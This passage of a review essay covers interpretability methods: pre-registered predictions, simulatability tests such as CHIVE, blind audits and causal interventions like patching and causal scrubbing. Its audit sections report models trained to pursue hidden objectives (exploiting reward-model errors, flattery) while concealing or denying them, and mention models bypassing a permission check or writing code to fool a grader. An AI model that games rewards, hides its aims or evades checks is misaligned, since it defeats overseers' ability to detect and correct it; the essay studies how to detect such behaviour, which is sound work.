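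Their explanation of why models differ also came after the results and doesn't fit them well. They suggest that models are easier to steer when their layers always push towards minus, and harder to steer when their layers amplify whichever sign is already ahead. But Llama, which they class as a pure amplifier, was one of the easiest models to steer.

Another finding from their exploratory work is more convincing. On determinants, Phi-4 typically scored the wrong sign 17.8 logits above the right one (logits are the raw scores a model converts into probabilities). The gap was below 8 in nearly all the other models' batches. A larger gap should be harder to overturn, and a team could now register that prediction for models nobody has tried to steer.

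### Other registered studies from 2026

In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) predicted that planes defined by two active sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 would have more holonomy than planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. Holonomy is, roughly, how much a small region of activation space twists. The planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy, and the confidence interval excluded any increase.

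The only person who recorded a prediction expected the opposite of this result. Yet someone who saw only the result could easily explain it, perhaps by saying that a network keeps its meaningful directions smooth so that later layers can read them. Richards lists several possible causes without settling on one. The plan also allowed a verdict of "undefined" where the data could not support a comparison, and one of its three hypotheses received that verdict.

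In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied a small language model that learned and then lost a rule. Early in training, it correctly continued prompts such as "Sue cried because" with "she" in 94% of tests, but later it nearly always preferred "he". They registered 42 predictions about this and related behaviour. Twenty-two passed, 12 failed, and 8 could not be scored because a measurement or an intervention failed a check set in advance.

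The researchers correctly predicted that editing the training text to contradict the rule would destroy it. They also predicted that adding supporting examples would bring the rule back after the ordinary text had driven it out, but it didn't recover in any of the three runs at any dose. Without the second prediction, readers might have assumed that they had always expected rules to be easier to destroy than to restore.

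Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, froze 81 predictions about merged models, which are made by adding the weight changes from separately trained models. Researchers often blame failed merges on interference they measure inside the model. Zhu removed all the measured interference, but this repaired none of the failures.

The first 14 predictions came with confidence levels. Seven held, four failed and three were partly right. Seven of the later ones had both a percentage and a clear outcome, and their average Brier score was 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Seven predictions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting, but the score suggests that the results were not obvious beforehand, even to the person who designed the experiments.

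### Who keeps the record

Most of these studies rely on git files that the researchers keep themselves. This is weaker than registration with an outside body, because git takes its dates from the user's own computer and users can rewrite its history. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of a language model tuned for questions about longevity, acknowledges this problem. It gives a hash of its plan, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash lets readers check that a copy is genuine but doesn't prove when the researchers wrote the plan, and only a private repository records the date.

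Automatic safeguards help only if someone switches them on. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a program its team wrote to block publication of any paper without an earlier dated plan. The team later found no evidence that anyone had connected it. Their two pilot experiments ran and received verdicts within about 15 minutes.

An outside registry can't stop someone from downloading an open model, running an experiment in a few minutes and registering the "prediction" afterwards. Jessica says of her form that "it's still an honor system". Predictions about networks that don't exist yet are harder to fake. Li and Sreedhar trained 18 extra runs, which they have not examined, and reserved them for later predictions. A prediction deposited publicly about a model that another company has yet to release would be even more convincing.

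### Easy predictions and pilot studies

Researchers choose their own predictions, so they can choose ones that are bound to pass. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four pass marks for an explanation of a small transformer, but says the explanation meets three of them trivially on the original network. One of the three compared the explanation's weights with the network's, which had to match because the explanation consists of the network's own weights in a tidied form. The fourth was a real test, and the explanation narrowly failed it. The other three became real tests only on separately trained networks, where the explanation failed them too.

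Loose pass marks are harder to spot. Agarwal and colleagues counted steering as successful in Gemma if it changed at least 5% of the signs, and as unsuccessful in Phi-4 if it changed no more than 10%. A rate of 7% would have met both marks. The actual rates were 27% and 4%, so the overlap did not affect these results, but readers should not treat 23 out of 29 as a measure of how well the researchers understood the models. To judge a pass, readers need to know how likely it was if the explanation was wrong. A team can help them by writing down what a rival explanation predicts for the same test.

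Pilot studies can make a prediction more likely to succeed than it looks. Zhu froze some predictions after seeing two pilot cases. Agarwal and colleagues set their pass marks using the first batch of data, and for later models they also drew on results from earlier ones. Their forecast for Phi-4 may therefore have relied more on expecting new cases to resemble old ones than on deduction from a theory of how the model works.

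A test of this kind still guards against patterns that appeared in the first batch only by chance. Teams need pilots because without them they would often choose a useless measure or an impossible pass mark. Richards limited the damage by reserving some data for pilot work and correcting an error in the design before collecting any of the experimental data. Researchers should also report what the pilot showed, so readers can see how much of the answer the team already knew.

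### Whether registration works elsewhere

Evidence from other sciences on whether registration helps is mixed. Choi cites studies finding that researchers often depart from their registered plans, and one that found no sign that registration prevents selective analysis. By one estimate, nearly half of the plans on a popular registry have not led to a publication, and a quarter remain unpublished because the results were not clearly positive. A 2023 paper's main claim was that rigorous methods, including registration, had produced highly replicable findings. Critics pointed out that the researchers had not registered that claim, and the paper was later retracted.

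The results are better for Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the researchers collect data. Registered Reports have fewer positive findings than ordinary studies. If selective reporting had nothing to do with the difference, more than 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary studies would have to be true, which is hard to believe. So having someone outside the team read the plan and hold the team to it seems to matter a good deal.

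### Room for exploration

The most serious worry about registering predictions is that interpretability is too young for it. Nobody could have registered the Fourier method for modular addition before finding it. One of Jessica's students realised that his earlier work on behaviours in transformers would have been hard to register because it was exploratory. Some researchers prefer to study networks "without a priori theories", building up from the smallest parts so that their expectations don't mislead them.

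Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, doubt that anyone can work without assumptions, because researchers still have to choose which parts to examine, what to change and which behaviours to measure. They compare trying to work this way with attempts to explain the mind by mapping every connection in the brain, which critics say promised too much and delivered too little. Researchers who don't state their assumptions also leave them untested.

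The point about assumptions is fair, but researchers don't need to register their exploration. Statisticians who separate exploring from testing ask only that nobody use the same data for both. A team can explore a network for months without a plan, and needs to write down a prediction only when it has a claim it wants others to believe. Writing down and testing a prediction about a single attention head might take an afternoon and a few hundred sentences the team hasn't looked at yet.

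## Testing what an explanation lets people predict

The team that proposes an explanation is poorly suited to test how well it lets people predict the network's behavior. Its members have seen pilot results and know how similar parts of the network behave, so their predictions may succeed for reasons the written explanation leaves out. A fairer test is to give the explanation to another person or model, hide the outcome, and ask for a prediction. Researchers call this a test of simulatability because the reader has to simulate the network using the explanation.

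Other readers have to predict the same cases without the explanation, since people can often guess a good deal from the input alone. What the explanation contributes is its uplift:

uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If readers predict correctly 80% of the time with an explanation and 78% of the time without it, the explanation has improved their accuracy by only two percentage points.

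### Scoring a description of one neuron

Bills and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated a test of this kind in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and asked it to describe what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only this description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The description's score was essentially the correlation between the estimated and real activations, so 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant no relation. Most descriptions scored poorly. Cammarata, who started the project, says about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

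Even the high scores were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated each of the highest-scoring descriptions as a strict claim that the neuron is active on all text about the concept and on no other text. They counted errors in both directions and found many. Changing the neurons' activations also had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

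These results concern an old model and an early method. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that need less compute. In detection, a judge model reads a description of a feature and picks out the passages on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some words highlighted and decides whether the feature is active on those words. These tests make it practical to score huge numbers of features, but features from random networks can also score well on them.

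Scores also depend heavily on which passages the test includes. Suppose a neuron is active on 40 of 10,000 passages, and those 40 are all about bread. Its label is "food", which fits 400 of the 10,000. If a researcher tests the label only on the passages that activate the neuron most, it fits every one. But someone who used the label to predict when the neuron is active would expect activity on all 400 food passages and be wrong about 360 of them.

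Adding random passages does little to expose a label that is too broad. The label "food" correctly covers all the passages that activate the neuron and wrongly covers only about 3.6% of the others, so it would be right about 98% of the time on a test with equal numbers of each. The test needs near misses, such as passages about soup, to expose the mistake. It also needs passages that activate the neuron weakly, because a label can fit the strongest activations and fail on the rest.

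### How researchers tested the 2026 claims about neurons

Tigges and colleagues reported 95% accuracy for their neuron descriptions, but that figure has this weakness because it comes from telling activating passages from random text. They also ran two harder tests. In the first, they ablated a neuron, which made the model worse at predicting text, and then replaced the missing activations with ones simulated from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. In the second, they used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That would be difficult with a label as loose as "food", although one very successful passage doesn't show that every passage fitting the label would work.

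Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He bases this estimate on what he calls preliminary audits, and says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job.

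In one of Cammarata's examples, an automated tool reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* also had unrelated functions. Cammarata found that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool had missed because it only looked at the preceding text. He may well be right, but he explained the exception after seeing it. To test his revised description, other people could use it to predict the neuron's activations on new text.

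In late November 2026 inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure. The neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied belong to "experts", separate blocks of neurons that each receive only some of the tokens. In two other models with experts, inneratom-ai had earlier found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens between experts. The same may be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used, but inneratom-ai had not yet checked.

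In Anthropic's research on neurons, Shone and Dunlap measured how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's running vector at the same moment. A neuron could never do this and still have several roles at different times, so the test doesn't establish that each neuron has one role, although the research is sometimes taken as support for that idea. One neuron they describe adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John. Someone could therefore predict a neuron's activations quite well from its description and still not know how it affects the output.

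### Giving people pictures of features

Researchers who study image networks often explain a feature with a feature visualisation, an artificial picture adjusted by computer to activate the feature as strongly as possible. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether these pictures help people predict what activates a feature. Some participants studied the artificial pictures for a feature, and others studied ordinary photographs that strongly activate it, which were meant only as a baseline. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the feature more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Those who had seen the artificial pictures were right 82% of the time, and those who had seen the photographs were right 92% of the time.

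In a follow-up with a harder task, *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked which copy would activate the feature more. People were right 68% of the time after seeing feature visualisations, 66% to 67% after seeing other kinds of pictures, such as ordinary photographs, and 60% with no explanation. Feature visualisations therefore raised accuracy by about eight points. Comparing the 68% with the 50% expected from guessing would have overstated that gain as 18 points.

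Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) then collected more than 130,000 responses about nine image networks for *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. None of the newer networks was easier for people to predict than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network whose late layers Cammarata says misled the field. Cammarata retrained it with improvements to its architecture and reports that 99% to 100% of neurons in its last layer are now easily interpretable, up from almost none. The two findings are compatible, since the networks are different. But Cammarata's figure is for how interpretable the neurons look, not what strangers can predict about them, so his retrained network would be a good candidate for Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment.

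### CHIVE

A label for one neuron is a small part of what people want from interpretability. They usually want to know why a model did something, and testingthewaters suggests a simple test for such explanations: whether you learn more from them than from reading the prompt. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program had already run a similar test. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE that finds odd behaviour in a language model and works out which changes to the prompt would stop it.

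In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a computer program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min.

randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, because the random number it uses is at least 0 and less than 1. Gemma usually gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" may have caused this error. If so, changing them should remove it even though the arithmetic stays the same. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt and in 1 of 30 after the names were changed to "a" and "b".

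CHIVE finds such cases in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit it collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
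4. A judge model checks how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured results, not the agent's explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turned each result into a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it changed the rate by no more than 15. The false claims are plausible because each is an idea the agent thought worth testing. After removing vague behaviours and edits that changed several things at once, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

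Predictors then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some saw only the transcript of the conversation. Others could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. A sparse autoencoder listed the active features with their descriptions. A natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to put activations into words, described the activations at chosen tokens. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and predictors could ask it anything.

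Each score below is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
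| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more or fewer tool calls changed Opus's score by at most 0.012, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this produced no uplift. They had little reason to want this outcome, because they had helped to develop two of the three tools.

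### Why the tools added nothing

The tools influenced the predictors at least sometimes. In one case, the predictor's probability for a true claim rose from 0.25 to 0.72 after descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder suggested that Gemma was repeating a memorised association.

In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked about the goals that Twitch streamers set but didn't name a channel, and Gemma looked up one called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed that setting, Gemma stopped looking up xqc. The predictor noticed where the name came from when it didn't have the descriptions, and it gave the true claim a probability of 0.56. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers. With these descriptions, the predictor concluded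 that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that the setting didn't matter, and its probability fell to 0.32.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for a general reason in 479 true claims. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the information the predictor already had from the transcript improved its score by only 0.001.

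The tool also made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. As a result, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. A researcher who tested only false claims would have concluded that the tool helps.

Explanations can also help one reader and mislead another. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in words, then gave the explanations to other models that had to judge the same kind of claim. Weak models predicted better with the explanations than without them, but strong models predicted worse because the explanations confidently described specific edits and often got them wrong.

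### Could anyone have guessed the cause?

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to suggest why a model did something. In one, a model ignored a wrong answer from a calculator because it had already worked out the right one. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause, repeating this ten times for each model and case. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten in every case, and usually much more often.

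This is a rare direct measurement of whether an interpretability finding was foreseeable. It uses guesses from models that had not been exposed to the paper, rather than anyone's sense that the finding was obvious. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally included clues. Also, one of the four cases was planning in rhymed poetry, which Anthropic had already written about in 2025, and the training data of the newer of the two models may have covered that work.

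Someone can also have the right answer among three guesses without knowing which one is right. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, they argue, the ability to choose between guesses is important to improve, and a tool that offers another plausible explanation is probably of limited use to someone who already has several. They still consider new ideas valuable in other work, such as identifying a trait that researchers have trained into a model.

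### What the result leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why CHIVE doesn't settle whether activation-reading tools are valuable. Its questions are about what an edit does, which anyone who can run the model can find out without a tool by trying the edit. Developers use the tools for questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model privately recognised that it was being tested. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might be represented more clearly inside the model.

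Developers also often want to know what a model believed rather than what would have changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues accept that detecting a belief can be useful in itself, but point out that claims about beliefs usually imply something causal. For example, saying that a model regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it considered the bypass illegitimate. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive for now. They also note that most of the case studies Anthropic publishes with its models don't report what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

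The test was limited to tools that read activations, but the information might also be available from the model's weights or circuits. Predictors couldn't change the prompt or the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, since some effects may be impossible to foresee without trying the edit.

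These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work on harder questions. The explanations in CHIVE are also about which part of a prompt matters, not the steps inside the network. A correct account of a circuit could help people repair a model even if it didn't improve anyone's score on this test.

### Blind audits

The same kinds of tools have done better in blind audits, in which researchers train an unusual trait into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In the best-known case, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers taught a model about dozens of invented errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those errors and to keep this aim secret.

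Four teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to elicit the objective from the model. The fourth team, the black-box baseline, could only prompt the model, and it failed. Because the baseline is a single team that lacked the training data as well as the weights, the comparison can't show how much the other teams gained from looking inside the network.

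Later audits use AI agents instead of human teams, which makes the audits repeatable. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an agent working alone on the same model identified the hidden objective 13% of the time. Combining findings from many separate investigations raised this to 42%. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They then gave an agent different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts.

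Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons also help an auditor find hidden behaviour. They compare each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. This is a sensible way to find what a known round of training changed, but it is harder to apply to a trait that a model acquired during its main training, because there may be no otherwise similar model without the trait.

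### Why planted traits may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a trait in a model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training also leaves strong biases in the model's activations, from which researchers can work out what the training was about using simple tools. These biases appear even in the activations for the first few tokens of unrelated text. An auditor may therefore identify the subject of the training without understanding how the trait works.

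Researchers have trained models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. One successful strategy for finding the word is to look at which concepts are active just before the model begins its answer and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. The secret word stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. But the words "max" and "min", which caused Gemma's mistake about randomNum, were in the prompt. The auditor needed to know which of the many ordinary words there had caused the mistake, and Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools seldom provided this information.

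Methods that do well on a planted cause can do much worse on other tests. Karvonen and colleagues cite Hase and Potts (2026), who studied how faithfully models report the reasons for their answers. Hase and Potts's method gained 35 percentage points when the researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 points in a more general test on benchmark questions. The way a trait is planted also matters. In AuditBench, traits were easier to find if the model had learned them from invented documents rather than from example conversations.

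Planted traits can be harder to find in one respect, because researchers often train the model to deny them, whereas Gemma was not hiding anything about randomNum. But an auditor, unlike an ordinary user, knows that there is probably a trait to find. Organisers could remove this advantage by including some models with no planted trait, without telling auditors which ones. They could then count how often auditors report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

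## Causal interventions and what they leave open

The models that judged claims in CHIVE had to predict the effect of an edit without making it. Researchers who can run the network can make the edit and measure its effect, which is the most direct evidence for a claim about a mechanism. But they still choose what to edit, how to measure the effect and how to describe it, often after seeing earlier results.

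### Three ways to change a network

In an ablation, a researcher runs the model on a set of prompts, then runs it again with one part's output replaced. The replacement can be zero, the part's average output, or its output on another prompt chosen at random. Later parts may never have received a zero from that part during training, so accuracy can fall because the input is unfamiliar and not because information is missing. Outputs from other prompts are more realistic, but the result varies with the prompt chosen, so researchers have to average over many prompts.

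Activation patching takes three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate them with landmarks:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one part's activation with the saved one.

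If the third run gives "Paris" and the second gave "Rome", that part probably carries information the model uses to name the city.

Steering needs no matched pair of prompts. The researcher picks a direction d and adds a multiple of it to an activation h while the model runs, which gives

h + αd.

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. The vector d might be, for example, the average difference between the model's activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers.

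### The patching score

If F measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer, the score for part k, as Lan and colleagues define it, is

Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k patched) − F(corrupted run).

F is often the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. Suppose "Paris", the right answer, is 4 logits ahead of "Rome" in the clean run and 3 behind in the corrupted run. Patching head A puts Paris 0.5 ahead, so the head scores 0.5 − (−3) = 3.5. Researchers usually divide this score by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, here 7, which gives 0.5 and means that head A restores half of what the corruption removed. Patching head B leaves Paris 5 behind, for a score of −2 before dividing, so head B pushes the output away from the right answer.

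### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Ablation tests whether a part of the network is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Patching the part's clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient, meaning that restoring it alone brings the behaviour back, at least while the rest of the network works as usual.

Ablation and patching can give conflicting results. Suppose a model needs both head A and head B to name a city. Ablating either head removes the correct answer, but patching only one doesn't restore it. If instead each head can do the job alone, patching either one restores the answer, but ablating only one has no effect. A team that ran only one kind of test would miss both heads in one of these cases.

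An intervention is specific if it changes the behaviour being studied but not others, and if intervening on similar parts of the model doesn't have the same effect. According to Mechanistic Validity's guide *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a high patching score doesn't establish specificity without a random baseline.

Suppose that adding a "refusal direction" makes a model refuse 80% of the requests it would normally answer. The researcher should also add random directions of the same length. If those cause 60% refusals, most of the effect comes from disturbing the model. Adding the refusal direction at other layers or positions, called matched sites, tests whether the location matters. In a dose-response test, the researcher multiplies the direction by different values of α, including negative ones. Refusals should rise gradually as α increases and fall when it is negative.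 If they appear only at values that also ruin the model's grammar, damage is the likelier explanation. The researcher should also measure arithmetic performance and the loss on ordinary text to check for unrelated effects.

These controls can show that the direction affects refusals in particular, but not that its label is right, because a direction for "danger" or "rudeness" might have the same effect.

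### Causal scrubbing

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal scrubbing, a method that tests a whole explanation at once. Any explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps the explanation allows and checks whether the model still behaves the same way.

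Suppose someone claims that a network accepts a string of brackets whenever the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, that head A compares the two numbers, and that no other head matters. The test would go like this:

1. Take a string that the network accepts, such as (()).
2. Replace head A's activation with its activation on another string in which the numbers match, such as)(.
3. Replace every other head's activation with its activation on a random string.
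4. Check whether the network still accepts the original string, and repeat with many other strings.

If head A tracks whether the brackets nest properly, the swap in step 2 will make the network reject `(())`, because `)(` is badly nested. If another head matters, step 3 will show it.

Researchers often report the share of the loss recovered,

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model),

where L_random is the loss when outputs have nothing to do with inputs. If that loss is 4, the model's own loss is 2 and the loss after all the swaps is 2.5, the explanation recovers 1.5/2, or 75%.

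A single successful ablation is consistent with almost any explanation of what a part does, since nearly all of them predict some damage when an important part is removed. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test because it scrambles every part and distinction that the researchers left out of their explanation. If something they omitted matters, the explanation's score falls. Redwood Research's series of posts *Causal Scrubbing* used the method to refine explanations of induction in a small language model and of a network that classifies strings of brackets.

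A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is right, however. The claim that the output depends on the entire input in some unspecified way allows no swaps, so it scores 100% while explaining nothing. Researchers can also revise an explanation until it scores well on the prompts they have, so they need to test the final version on new ones.

Circuits can also include unnecessary connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, how far that behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain anything unnecessary. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model. A reader of the original diagrams could probably have thought of a use for the removed connections, even though they contributed little.

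### Choices that change the result

Even a simple patching experiment involves many decisions. Zhang and Nanda repeated published analyses with different settings to see how much these decisions matter.

In 2022 Meng and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its subject. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16 when they used noise. The peak was hardly noticeable when they swapped in a similar subject instead, for example by replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. Patching several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done, also exaggerated the pattern. With noise and probability as the metric, the effect of patching layers together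 peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching them one at a time.

In another much-studied task, a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 Small had found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name and two heads that make that name less likely. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary".

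The metric matters because a probability can't go below zero. With the names swapped, the model gave the right name only a 3% chance, so a head that works against it could lower that chance by at most three points. Measuring the logit difference revealed both opposing heads, but measuring probability revealed only one. In the Paris example, if Paris and Rome are the only possible answers, head B's score of −2 lowers the chance of Paris from 4.7% to 0.7%, while a score of +2 would raise it to 27%.

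Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise, and measuring the effect with the logit difference. They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. Name mover heads normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name, but with noise they give 26% and 21% to the two names.

Each setting is easy to defend after the fact. Two kinds of corruption, three metrics and two choices of word already give 12 analyses. A team that ran all 12 and published the one with the sharpest peak could believe it had found the proper settings. Readers can judge the peak only if the team fixed the settings beforehand or reports the other 11.

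### When other parts compensate

An ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the answer's logit. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit while all other layers' outputs stay the same. The total effect is the change in the logit after ablating the layer and letting later layers react.

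In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation might also disrupt later layers. Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablating a layer that directly contributes 2 logits would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6.

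Researchers who attribute an ablation's unexpectedly small effect to spare heads can test that explanation. If other parts of the model compensated, their direct effects should change after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues show how to measure this change.

McGrath and colleagues' model compensated for disabled parts even though it had trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. Researchers who had earlier seen similar backup heads in GPT-2 suggested that dropout was responsible. That explanation seems natural because a network trained with parts missing would learn to work without them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that the compensation may instead arise because training itself sometimes breaks parts of the network.

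*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in networks that nobody had ablated. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, whereas for random vectors of the same size it would rarely fall outside ±0.03. Interventions confirmed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution.

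Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why steering often has to be extremely strong, since the next layer may cancel part of what the researcher adds. It can't be the whole reason, because they found no such pattern in Microsoft's Phi models, and Phi-4 was the model that resisted steering in the study of sign errors.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Meng and colleagues used their patching result to choose where to edit. Their method, ROME, slightly changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with, say, "Rome". The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the model stored the fact there.

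Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing results did not predict where editing would work. Edits also succeeded in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored. Many other papers had supported a claimed location by editing there, without editing a matched site as a control. Hase, Bansal and colleagues point out that success at one location doesn't show that editing works better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the edit has to be there, or that it is the best place to edit.

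### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer an explanation that also casts doubt on some kinds of patching. Researchers often patch only one direction v of an activation instead of the whole. If v has length 1, h is the activation on the current prompt and h′ is the activation on the other prompt, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

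One popular method, distributed alignment search, uses training to find the direction v that, when patched, best produces the desired change in output. Makelov and colleagues argue that this method can find a direction the model doesn't use.

Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, so it outputs x. Only the third value carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second could change the output but is dormant, since it is always 0.

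Patching from input 5 into input 1 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes the first two values, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch left the third value, which carries the input, unchanged. The difference in the disconnected first value activated the dormant second value.

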